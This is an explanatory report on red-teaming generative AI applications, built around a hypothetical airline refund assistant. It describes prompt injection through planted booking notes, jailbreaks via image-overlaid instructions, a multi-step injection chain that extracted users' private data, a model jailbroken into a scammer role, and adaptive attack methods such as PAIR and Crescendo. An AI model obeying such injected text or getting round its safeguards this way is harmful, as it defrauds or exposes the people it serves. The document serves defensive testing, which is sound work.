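# Red-teaming generative AI applications: how it differs from testing models, and the case for wider access

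## Models, applications and the two kinds of test

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the large neural networks that do this. Many more companies build products on networks they rent or download for free instead of training their own. A *model* is the network as its developer offers it. An *application* is the product built on it, with its own instructions, data, software tools, filters, permissions and user interface.

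Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before a malicious attacker does. The term covers attacks on both models and applications, and there is reason to do both. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that a weakness in one model can affect many applications, while each application can open new routes of attack, for instance by putting a company's private data within reach.

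### An airline's support assistant

In a hypothetical example, a passenger tells the assistant on an airline's website that the airline canceled her flight and she wants her money back. The assistant looks up her booking, fetches the refund policy, works out that she qualifies and sends the money to her card.

The airline rents the underlying model from a developer. The developer trained it on a vast body of text, which produced a pretrained model, and then trained it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The training that teaches it to refuse is called safety training. The airline can switch to another model, and some developers let customers add a little training of their own (fine-tuning), but the developer controls everything else about the model.

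In the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, the airline tells the model to answer questions about this airline only, be polite, and promise nothing that the policy does not provide. Model developers publish rules on whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2026 survey of prompt attacks, summarizes those rules as a ranking. The model developer's system prompt has full authority, and the prompt of the company that builds the application ranks just below it, along with most tool descriptions.

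The refund policy is long and changes often, so instead of training the model on it, the airline uses a search program to find the relevant passages and add them to the model's input along with the passenger's question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The airline owns the policy documents and decides who may edit them. It has less control over the booking records, because people outside the airline, including passengers and travel agents, can enter text in them, such as names, meal requests and notes about wheelchairs.

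Tools let the assistant take actions. To use one, the model produces a request in a fixed format, such as a call to the refund tool with a booking number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. An application that works in this loop is an *agent*. The airline's engineers write the tools and set permissions that the model can't change, such as whose bookings the assistant may open, how much it may refund, and whether a member of staff has to approve. *Guardrails* are filters or checks outside the model that screen inputs, outputs or tool calls. For example, a guardrail might block any reply that contains a full card number. The airline can write its own guardrails or buy them.

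Finally there are the users, whom nobody controls. Most of them want a refund they are owed.

Several organizations have tried to settle who is responsible for which layer. Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI uses three layers (platform, application and usage) and generally assigns security to whoever performs the task. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, published its own *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* in 2026. According to *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026), it has five layers, from the business that uses the system down to the model provider, and requires each activity to have exactly one accountable party. This rule is easy to apply to the refund limit, since only the airline can set it. It is harder to apply to the booking notes, because a passenger writes the note, the airline stores it, and a developer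 trained the model that reads it. If the note misleads the model, all three contributed to the result.

### Attacks that arrive as text

The booking notes matter because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST traces many of the weaknesses in such applications to this shared channel. The system prompt, the policy extract, the booking record and the passenger's message all reach the model as text. Training makes the model more likely to treat the system prompt as instructions and the booking record as information, but nothing guarantees that it will. NIST compares this with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website runs text typed by a visitor as a database command.

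*Prompt injection* is text that a model wrongly obeys as an instruction. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) credits the name to Willison, who used it for attacks on early applications of OpenAI's GPT-3 in which a user's input overrode the operator's instructions. In this direct form, the passenger types the text herself. Greshake and colleagues later added *indirect* prompt injection, where the text arrives in a document, an email, a web page or the result of a tool. For example, someone could put an instruction in the special-requests field of a booking, where the assistant would read it on opening the record. NIST notes that in many such cases the victim is the application's own user.

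How dangerous an injection is depends a good deal on where the application puts the text. Greshake and colleagues concluded that indirect injection is more dangerous than direct injection, since one malicious document can affect any number of users. This is right for a policy page that the assistant fetches in every refund conversation, but less obviously right for a booking note, which comes up only when somebody asks about that booking.

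A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safety training or its instructions forbid. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish jailbreaks from injections. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to extract content that the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to override a trusted instruction. Under these definitions, an attack can be one without being the other. A message that makes a support bot recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. If a model has no system prompt and a user gets forbidden content from it with an emotional story, that is only a jailbreak, since there was no trusted instruction to override. NIST instead classifies jailbreaks as attacks by the primary user, but also describes indirect injections that contain a jailbreak.

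*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from direct injections by whether the request would be acceptable in some setting. Help with a biological weapon is unacceptable in every setting, so asking for it is a jailbreak. Revealing a company's pricing method might be acceptable in an internal audit, so a customer who tricks the assistant into revealing it has performed a direct injection. An agent that resists every jailbreak can therefore still be vulnerable to injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) adds that in both cases the person typing is entitled to give the agent instructions, unlike someone who plants instructions in a booking note.

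If "jailbreak" is used broadly to include breaking the application's instructions, one message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection. For someone testing the airline's assistant, the label matters less than who wrote the attack text and whose rule it breaks. Safety training doesn't specifically train a model to refuse an undeserved refund, because refunds are ordinary transactions.

### What red-teaming has come to mean

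The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, traces the term "red-teaming" to American military simulations during the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. Security professionals adopted it for exercises in which one group tries to break into a building or computer network as a real intruder would, while another group defends it. AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity.

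The term "red-teaming" lost part of its cybersecurity meaning when it was applied to AI models. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models by typing prompts meant, for example, to make a model insist on a wrong answer in arithmetic or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET objects that this is closer to stress-testing software than to what a cyber red team does. Nobody in such an exercise tries to steal the model, corrupt its training data or extract private files through a connected service. This narrower usage also emphasizes safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending the system against attackers). An airline assistant that invents a bereavement discount has a safety problem. If a stranger can use it to read other people's passport numbers, it has a security problem, which a team that only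 looks for offensive or false replies may miss.

Official definitions did not settle what counts as red-teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which fits nearly any careful test. At a CSET workshop in December 2024, participants from universities, government and companies generally agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods and that no best practices for it exist. But CSET's *How to Improve AI Red Teaming* (2025), which came out of the workshop, notes that some practitioners also count safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. It also found people using "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which is testing a system to learn what it can do.

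*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a different criticism, that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has narrowed to a search for flaws in models. The paper proposes work at two levels. Micro-level red-teaming examines the model, while macro-level red-teaming covers the whole system through seven stages, from inception to retirement. A macro-level team could have asked the airline, before anyone wrote code, whether a chatbot should issue refunds at all. That question is worth asking, but it is far from what most people now mean by red-teaming.

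*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed proposal for ending the split between AI red-teaming and cybersecurity. It argues that AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming and should develop within it. Real attackers exploit the weakest link, whether that is a neural network or a badly configured server. A team that tests only the AI, or only the conventional software, is therefore not imitating an attacker, which is the defining feature of red-teaming. In a review the paper cites, covering 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, no cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper reported scanning the target for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software flaws. The gap is wide, although the review covers only published work, which may differ from what companies do privately.

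Some researchers disagree, arguing that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate centers for reporting AI flaws and separate reward programs for finding them, and they worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers do not respect this difference, even if it exists. That seems right for refund fraud, but it is less persuasive for harms that involve no intruder, such as a chatbot that reinforces a lonely user's delusions. When such harms are in scope, Sinha and colleagues advise teams to consult psychologists or sociologists, and they grant that cyber red teams have mostly worried about damage to organizations. A merged profession would have to learn a lot that security people do not know now.

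### Two distinctions that people run together

Whether a tester examines a model or an application does not determine how they test it. Much writing on the subject treats these two questions as one by contrasting "evaluating models" with "red-teaming applications".

The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a fair guide to common usage. An evaluation is any systematic assessment of an AI model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or effects. A benchmark is a standard test on a fixed set of tasks, used to compare systems. A capability test measures what a system can do and how well. One demanding form is the uplift study, which compares how people perform a task with and without the AI. Red-teaming is a kind of evaluation that searches systematically for vulnerabilities, limitations or routes to misuse. It differs from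 a benchmark chiefly in that red-teamers can follow up an odd answer instead of putting the same questions to every model.

In red-teaming, a *probe* is a single test input or test conversation. A *judge*, which may be a person, a written rule or another model, determines whether the probe caused a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of probes that caused a failure.

Models and applications can each be tested with or without red-teaming. The developer of the airline's model runs benchmarks on it and may also red-team it. OpenAI, for example, has brought in outside red-teamers for its frontier models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. The airline might test its assistant without red-teaming by running five hundred scripted refund requests through it every night and checking the amounts. Or it might hire people to try to steal refunds. Only the last of these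 is *application red-teaming*, which is adversarial testing of a whole application against the harms that matter where people use it. Benchmarks, capability tests and red-teaming of the model on its own are all *model-level evaluation*.

*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) separates models, products and systems. A product is what this section has called an application. A system is the product in its surroundings, including the monitoring, the engineers and the users. If a fraud analyst at the airline notices twelve refunds going to one card overnight and freezes the account, the system has worked, although the product failed twelve times. "System" has another common meaning. Bengio and colleagues use it for a model combined with other components such as a chat interface, which Wang and colleagues would call a product. A claim to have tested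 "at system level" can therefore mean either. The line between model and product is also unclear when a developer sells a model directly, with almost nothing around it.

Wang and colleagues draw the distinction to argue that red teams should test against the safety specification of a particular product. An application for novelists may reasonably allow scenes that a math tutor for children must not, so no single list of harmful outputs serves both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats red-teaming as a way to check whether a system meets its specification, and cautions that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells testing and would benefit if every product needed its own red team. Their point about specifications still holds, because whether a $400 refund is a failure depends on the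 airline's policy, which the model's developer has never seen.

### The two tests side by side

The table sets model-level evaluation beside application red-teaming, with the airline's assistant as the application.

| | Model-level evaluation | Application red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model, apart from any particular product | The whole assistant: model, system prompt, retrieval, tools, permissions, guardrails |
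| Threat model | Anyone who might misuse a general-purpose model, often with severe harms in view | Particular people with particular access, such as a dishonest passenger or a stranger who can write in a booking record |
| What counts as failure | Output that the developer's policy forbids, or a dangerous capability | A breach of the airline's rules or harm to its passengers, such as an undeserved refund or a leaked booking |
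| Tester's access | Anything from ordinary queries to the model's internal parameters | What a passenger can reach, plus any test accounts, logs or code that the airline shares |
| Who can fix it | Mainly the developer, through further training or filters | The airline, for every layer except the model |
| How long a result stays valid | Until the developer changes the model or someone invents a new attack | Until any layer changes, including a policy document, or someone invents a new attack |

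A *threat model* is a statement of who might cause harm, with what access, by what route and to whom. Wang and colleagues list the questions it should answer, including whether the attacker is the user or an outsider whose text the agent will read, what the attackers want, how many there are, and whether they can keep trying. The answers affect how much access a tester should have. A test is white-box if the tester can see the model's parameters and black-box if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. An attacker who has the parameters can usually remove the safety training with a little fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues think it unrealistic to study white-box attackers who never do so. An attacker who works through a website risks having the owner close the account. The airline's likely attackers are of this second kind, but its own testers can have more access. If they can read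 the refund tool's logs, they can see bad calls to the tool that the chat window didn't show.

The entry on who can fix a failure leaves out that some failures have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues observe that this is true of many well-known weaknesses of AI models, whereas a small code change often repairs an ordinary software flaw. Cybersecurity also has a few flaws that resist repair, such as the Spectre class in modern processors, and the industry manages them by blocking known attacks and making others harder to carry out. NIST similarly advises application designers to assume that the model will sometimes produce malicious output and to limit the damage it can do. When a red team shows that a planted note can trigger a refund, the airline cannot retrain the model, but it can require a clerk's approval for any refund above $100.

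Results from both kinds of test go out of date. NIST warns that evaluations measure a model's vulnerability at one moment and may understate what attackers with more time, money or luck could find. CSET calls a red-teaming result a snapshot, which can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Application results go out of date sooner because more people can change an application than a model. If the airline's legal department edits the refund policy, for example, the assistant is no longer quite the system that the red team tested.

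Some failures can be found by only one of the two kinds of test. Suppose the model underneath the airline's assistant could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The airline would never look for this, and it employs no virologists. If a tester did ask the assistant for such help, it would probably reply that it only discusses flights, which reveals almost nothing about what the model can do. The developer can test for this because it has expert testers and a version of the model without the airline's instructions.

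Suppose the refund tool checks whether a booking exists and whether the flight qualifies, but not whether the person in the chat owns the booking. A passenger enters a stranger's booking number and asks for the refund to go to a new card. The model follows the airline's instructions. The theft involves no jailbreak or injection, so it would succeed even if the model had passed every test its developer has devised. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that the right controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. Here the missing control is an ownership check in the refund tool, which would take a few lines of ordinary code.

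## How an application is red-teamed, and who does it

An attacker needs no clever prompt to exploit the missing ownership check in the airline's refund tool, so a tester who works through a list of known jailbreaks would probably miss it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who test Microsoft's AI products, advise red teams to start with the damage a failure could do and work back to how someone could cause it. In their experience, this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting with attack techniques.

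Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* breaks these down as 45% apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's word for AI assistants built into other software), so about three quarters were applications or parts of applications. Microsoft's paper on this work is good evidence of how an experienced team operates, but weak evidence of how well the work protects people. It offers lessons and case studies without counting the failures found, and Microsoft was testing its own products and sells both AI and security software.

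### From the harm back to the route

The airline's testers start by asking people in refunds, customer service and the legal department what could go badly wrong. The assistant could pay someone who is owed nothing, show one passenger's details to another, or promise something the policy does not provide. Guidance from Promptfoo, which sells testing software, mentions a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot. The assistant could also refuse a refund that a passenger is owed, which is easy to overlook because no attacker would want it.

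The testers then work back from each harm to its possible causes. Money could reach the wrong person because a passenger lies about why she missed her flight, because she types in a stranger's booking number, because an outsider plants an instruction in a booking note, or because an employee makes a mistake editing the refund policy. Each route involves a different person with different access, so each needs its own threat model.

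Such lists get long, so Bullwinkel and colleagues shorten them by looking at what the system can do and where people use it. A small model may not be able to decode base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, so testing it with encoded attacks would waste time. A larger model may decode a malicious instruction and follow it. The setting matters because the same model could help a novelist or summarize patients' medical records, and a mistake in a medical record could injure someone.

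Before testing begins, the testers and the airline agree on rules of engagement. According to Sinha and colleagues, in conventional cybersecurity these rules cover the scope, the threat model and the legal terms. The two sides also set red lines to prevent accidental damage and agree on when to disclose and fix what the testers find. The airline might supply test bookings and test payment cards, and require the testers to stop at once if a real passenger's details appear. Sinha and colleagues observe that AI red teams often lack explicit rules of this kind.

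The wording of the testers' instructions can also affect the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and automated methods, whose instructions ranged from a bare request to make the AI behave badly to long lists of harms with definitions. The researchers then used a model to rewrite five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave each version to an AI attacker, and recorded 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the description of the harm was very broad or very specific than when it was in between. They also succeeded more often with instructions that included examples, and less often with instructions that defined the harm explicitly.

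The attacker in that experiment was a language model, and the targets were models without an application around them. The exact pattern may therefore not hold for people testing a refund assistant. But Feffer and colleagues also argue that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal, and this surely applies to people too. If the airline's instructions mention only fraud, testers are unlikely to report that the assistant refuses refunds it should pay.

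### Describing an attack

Microsoft's team uses a fixed scheme to describe each attack or failure. The table applies the scheme to the planted booking note and to an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, in which an assistant summarizes a user's email.

| Part of the scheme | What it records | Email assistant | Airline assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An assistant that summarizes a user's email | The support assistant and its refund tool |
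| Actor | The person whom the testers imitate | A scammer | A stranger who can write in a booking record |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the exact steps for repeating it | The scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link | The stranger puts an instruction in the special-requests field, and the assistant later opens the record |
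| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model often fails to tell instructions from the user's data | The same flaw, plus a refund tool that pays any card the model names |
| Impact | The resulting harm | If the user clicks, the link could install malware or steal data | The refund goes to the stranger's card |

The scheme separates the weakness from the impact, which helps teams decide what to fix. The two assistants share a weakness, but the airline can prevent the theft by having the refund tool pay only the card used to buy the ticket, even if the weakness remains. Where possible, Microsoft's team also matches tactics and techniques to ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogs of attack methods from the nonprofit MITRE, so other security teams can recognize them.

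The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In one case Microsoft's testers played a user in distress over several conversations with a chatbot to see how it would respond, without trying to get around a safeguard. The possible impact was harm to the user's mental health, and the weakness was in how the developer had trained the model. Security engineers seldom know what a good reply to such a person looks like, so the team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Similarly, if a stranded passenger tells an airline's chatbot that she is running out of insulin, a reply that only discusses rebooking is a serious failure, even if it is polite and accurate.

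### Mapping, probing and chaining

Next the team maps the attack surface, which is every source of input to the assistant and everything the assistant can access or act on. At the airline, this includes the chat window, the booking notes and the refund tool.

If the airline also lets passengers upload a video of a damaged suitcase, the software that processes the video belongs on the map too, although it has nothing to do with language. One application that Microsoft's team tested used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common free program for handling video. According to SC Media, an attacker could potentially reach internal resources and gain extra privileges by uploading a malicious file. Testers could have found this flaw with a routine check of software versions, but not by typing prompts into the chat window.

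Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that testers start with simple probes. Researchers have developed attacks that use a model's internal parameters to compute inputs that break it, but these take a lot of computing power and usually require full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of web pages that had evaded an automated phishing detector, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos. Microsoft's own testers used an equally crude method on a model that accepted both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over a picture.

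Testers usually probe the parts of an application before attacking the whole. In the Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide, they try individual prompts, develop attack procedures, and then attack the entire system. At the airline, they would check whether the model ever obeys an instruction in a booking note, adjust the wording, and then see whether the assistant actually sends money. A filter, a permission setting or a clerk may stop an attack that works on the model. Because a model's replies vary, testers repeat each probe many times, often with software such as PyRIT, a free tool from Microsoft's team.

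Attackers can also chain weaknesses. In one Microsoft operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the application write a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script and extracted users' private data. They wrote all the injections by hand.

A chain against the airline could use more ordinary flaws. A tester persuades the assistant to list the details its refund tool needs, and learns that the tool accepts any card number. She also notices that a search by surname returns other people's booking numbers. Because the tool doesn't check who owns a booking, she can have another passenger's refund sent to her own card. An engineer who saw only the first finding might call it trivial, since a list of input fields is hardly a secret.

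### Judging, fixing and retesting

The severity of a failure depends on who loses what and how easily an attacker could repeat it. A low attack success rate can be misleading because an attacker may be able to try many times. Suppose a planted note triggers a refund in 2% of tries. If the tries are independent and the attacker can make 200 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A leak of passport numbers may deserve the highest severity rating even if the testers managed it only once.

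An automated judge needs the application's own rules. In Promptfoo's sample judge instructions, a reply saying the assistant has booked a flight to Paris fails because that assistant is not supposed to book flights.

A useful report lets an engineer repeat the attack. It gives the exact steps, the relevant logs, the versions of the model and the system prompt, and the testers' view of the severity. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. A weakness may need more than one fix. The ownership check blocks the theft that uses a stranger's booking number, but it may not stop the planted note if the real passenger is in the conversation. To stop the note, the airline could keep the special-requests field out of the model's input and restrict which cards the tool can pay.

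After the fix, the testers repeat the original attack and try variations on it. They also run ordinary refund requests to see whether the new check blocks honest passengers, such as a parent who booked for a child. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend several rounds of attack and repair until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. They aim to make a successful attack more expensive, because they don't expect any system to become completely safe.

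After a few rounds, the airline will have a stock of old attacks that it can rerun whenever something changes. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that red-teaming differs from benchmarking, although such a stock starts to resemble a benchmark. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined. When models gain a new ability, there may be no benchmark yet for the harms it makes possible, and a red team has to work out what those harms would look like.

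To study persuasion, Microsoft's team jailbroke an advanced model into accepting the role of a scammer and gave it information about persuasion techniques. They connected the model to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could talk to a victim aloud without a human scammer. Once a team understands a new harm like this one, it can write probes to measure the harm, and those probes can go into a later benchmark.

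### OWASP's eight phases

Microsoft's account describes how one very large company works. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes open security standards and guidance, has since written a procedure for other organizations. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which came out in October, divides the work into planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual's predecessor, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), was organized by what to examine: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and the behavior of the running system. The manual follows the order of the work instead, which is probably more useful to a team that has never red-teamed an application before.

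NeuralTrust (2026) described each phase when OWASP released a draft of the manual for public comment in July. NeuralTrust sells AI security software, contributed to the manual and has one of its jailbreak techniques in the appendix, so its praise is weak evidence of the manual's quality. Its description of the phases is specific, though, and most of them correspond to steps the airline's testers have already taken. In reconnaissance, for example, a tester might infer an application's model family from how it refuses unsafe requests.

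The main addition in this phase is testing for persistence, which means whether an attack can outlast a single conversation, for example by corrupting an agent's memory or its tools. If the airline's assistant keeps notes on frequent flyers, a false note that a passenger has already proved her identity could mislead it weeks later. Microsoft's experience suggests that persistence deserves separate attention. Microsoft (2026) lists memory poisoning among the existing problems that agents make worse, and after 12 months of red-teaming agents in use, the company added seven categories to its list of ways that agents fail.

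The draft also went further than Microsoft's paper on what should happen afterwards. It paired every confirmed attack with a way to detect it, so the airline would add the ownership check and set an alert for anyone who tries one booking number after another. Its measures of success included pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds. The planted note's 98% at 200 tries is an example.

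A weakness of the eight phases is that several describe the work of an intruder. A distressed passenger does no reconnaissance and exploits nothing. OWASP says the manual covers safety as well as security, but a team that followed the phases literally could easily plan for thieves and forget the woman with no insulin. Starting with the harm, as Microsoft does, protects better against this, and a team can do so in the manual's planning phase.

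### Who does the testing

In a small company, the people who built the application usually test it, because nobody else is available. They know where the refund tool's code is and can read its logs. But they are likely to test with the same assumptions that caused the application's flaws, for instance that a passenger will only enter her own booking number.

*PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper about a red-teaming tool, reports that companies increasingly spread red-teaming across policy analysts, domain experts, product managers and AI researchers, some of whom may not know the vocabulary of adversarial prompting. The product's release schedule also limits the time available for this work.

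A central red team like Microsoft's sees many products and can use a technique learned on one to test the next, but it cannot know every subject or region. In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts, according to Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports that the program includes a network of specialists in niche areas.

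Companies without a central team can hire contractors, who bring experience and some independence from the people who built the product. However, the client pays them and usually sets the scope. Domain experts don't need a technical background. At the airline, the best one might be a clerk who has spent ten years listening to false refund claims over the phone.

Experienced testers can still overlook users. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate collections of adversarial prompts. Some treated red-teaming as open exploration and others as sorting outputs into categories, depending partly on their academic background. The context, the type of interaction and the particular user are most of what an application tester has to examine, and the researchers conclude that the interviewees' ideas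 of risk led them to overlook all three.

### Between the finders and the fixers

The procedure assumes that a company wants to hear about its failures. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) examines what happens when a company does not. The researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company employees, contractors, university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert in crisis management. They recruited participants through professional and social networks and asked the first ones to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming.

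Eleven described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. At that point a serious finding means expensive changes and perhaps a missed launch. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win to avoid trouble later.

Another contractor helped test weather-prediction software. His team generated false disaster reports, which the leaders at first thought might be useful for social media promotion. Then the team showed that it could get into the underlying system and pause the weather sensors, an architectural flaw that the defenders could not fix. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, even though a red team is supposed to find such flaws.

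Ren and colleagues call this organizational resistance. They also describe companies that do just enough to satisfy a regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry and would aim to be "the second least". An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce them. Even if this kind of testing finds every banned word, it may reveal nothing about harms that are not on the list.

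The red teams were often small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team, and another red team was four part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to testers who had to view disturbing material. One woman said that in her company the work of checking AI-generated pornography had gradually moved from men to women, because managers thought women were less likely to quit. It is hard for people in these positions to tell a product director to delay a launch.

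The study cannot show how common any of this is, because its sample is small and comes from a single country, and participants suggested one another. The most striking stories also rest on one person's memory of a conflict in which that person took a side. A study of the defenders might include complaints about testers who reported trivial problems a week before launch. Lists of politically sensitive words are a bigger part of the job in China than in many other places, but the main cause of the conflict is not unique to China: a flaw costs more to fix once the product is nearly finished.

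Microsoft separates the people who find problems from the people who fix them, but several participants in the same interviews did both jobs, testing a system and then proposing repairs. One of them warned that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for flaws related to that training, and become less inventive. Testers sometimes need inside knowledge, though. The quickest way to find the missing ownership check, for example, is to read the refund tool's code. The airline could reasonably give some testers the code and others only the chat window.

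Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, along with research on the people who will use the product. The airline could ask how the refund tool will verify who owns a booking while the tool is still being designed, when answering the question takes an afternoon. The airline would still have to test the finished assistant, and it should decide in advance who receives the report. That person should have the authority to delay the launch and, preferably, a bonus that doesn't depend on the launch date.

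## The software that runs the tests

A tester can type a few dozen probes into the airline's assistant in an afternoon. She needs software to try each one a hundred times and to repeat the tests whenever the legal department edits the refund policy. Several of the best-known tools are free, and they share a basic design.

### Three roles and a loop

*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from the cybersecurity company NVISO, describes three roles. The target is the system under test, an attacking model writes probes suited to the application, and a grader judges the results. The software also needs a connection that carries probes to the target and returns whatever the tester can observe.

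Together the parts form a loop:

```
for each harm in the threat model:
    reset the test data
    history = empty
    repeat up to the turn limit:
        probe    = attacker.write(harm, history)
        response = connection.send(probe)
        verdict  = judge.check(harm, response)
        add probe, response and verdict to history
        if verdict is "failure": stop
    save history
```

Suppose the harm is a refund to a card other than the one used to buy the ticket. The attacker receives a description of the assistant and writes a message that a passenger might send. The connection delivers it through the website. The assistant replies and may call its refund tool, and the judge checks what happened against the rule about cards. If the judge finds no failure, the attacker reads the conversation and writes another message. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes the same cycle, which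 continues until the software finds a vulnerability or reaches a maximum number of attempts.

To test a planted booking note, testers must put the attack text in the record before the conversation starts. RAMPART, a testing tool from Microsoft, does this for them. In the sample code in Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*, it then restores the original content. If a test leaves a booking refunded, the assistant will refuse to refund it again in the next test, and the refusal will look like good security. A crash can also look like good security, so RAMPART has a separate error status for tests in which the infrastructure failed, according to Microsoft's *Overview* of the tool.

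Terms vary between tools. In NVIDIA's garak, the connection to the target is called a "generator", because the target generates text, and judges are called "detectors". In RAMPART, a "probe" checks for good behavior, such as whether an honest passenger gets her refund.

### Fixed probes and adaptive search

The attacker in the loop can be a file of prompts instead of a model. The software sends the prompts one after another, whatever the replies. A fixed set costs little to run, and because every run uses the same prompts, the airline can compare this week's assistant with last week's. But the software can't follow up on a reply. Suppose it sends a prompt requesting a refund on a stranger's booking, and the assistant answers that it needs the surname on the ticket. The software records a pass and goes on to the next prompt, whereas a thief would look up the surname and type it in.

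Adaptive search methods follow up on the target's replies. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers of Dreadnode, which sells testing software, reviews several earlier methods of this kind. In PAIR, an attacking model rewrites its probe after each reply. Tree of Attacks with Pruning pursues several lines of rewriting in parallel and drops the unpromising ones. Crescendo opens with harmless requests and escalates gradually. None of these methods requires access to the target's internal parameters, so they can work through an ordinary chat window.

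CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and placed the tools between two extremes. Benchmark-style tools come with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed threat model, while evaluation harnesses run tests that the user supplies. CSET's main example of a benchmark-style tool is garak, which it describes as centered on prompt injection, but that description is now too narrow. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 probes, some of them adaptive, for weaknesses that include data leakage, misinformation and jailbreaks. CSET's warning about upkeep still holds, because a fixed set covers new attacks only if a developer adds them, and many of the existing tools have no active developer.

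The airline can use both approaches, adding each successful attack from an adaptive search to its stock of old ones. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART as a tool engineers can use to turn a red team's findings into tests that run automatically whenever someone changes the code. A replayed attack can stop working for trivial reasons, such as a model update that changes how the assistant phrases its questions, which is another reason to try variations of it.

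### Scanning the model or testing the application

In *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial for the software company Red Hat, Aracan (2026) imagines a team that has just launched an internal chatbot. The security team asks whether anyone has checked that the chatbot resists jailbreaks. Aracan's solution is to run garak on the model behind it. This is a sensible first step because the team can do it immediately on hardware it already owns. But scanning the model cannot reveal which documents the chatbot will fetch for someone who shouldn't see them.

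The tools don't require this choice. Garak can connect to a web service as well as to a bare model. Promptfoo supports more than 30 kinds of target and can operate an application through a web browser, as a user would. But testers often have to do some work to set up the connection, and what they can observe through it limits what the judge can find.

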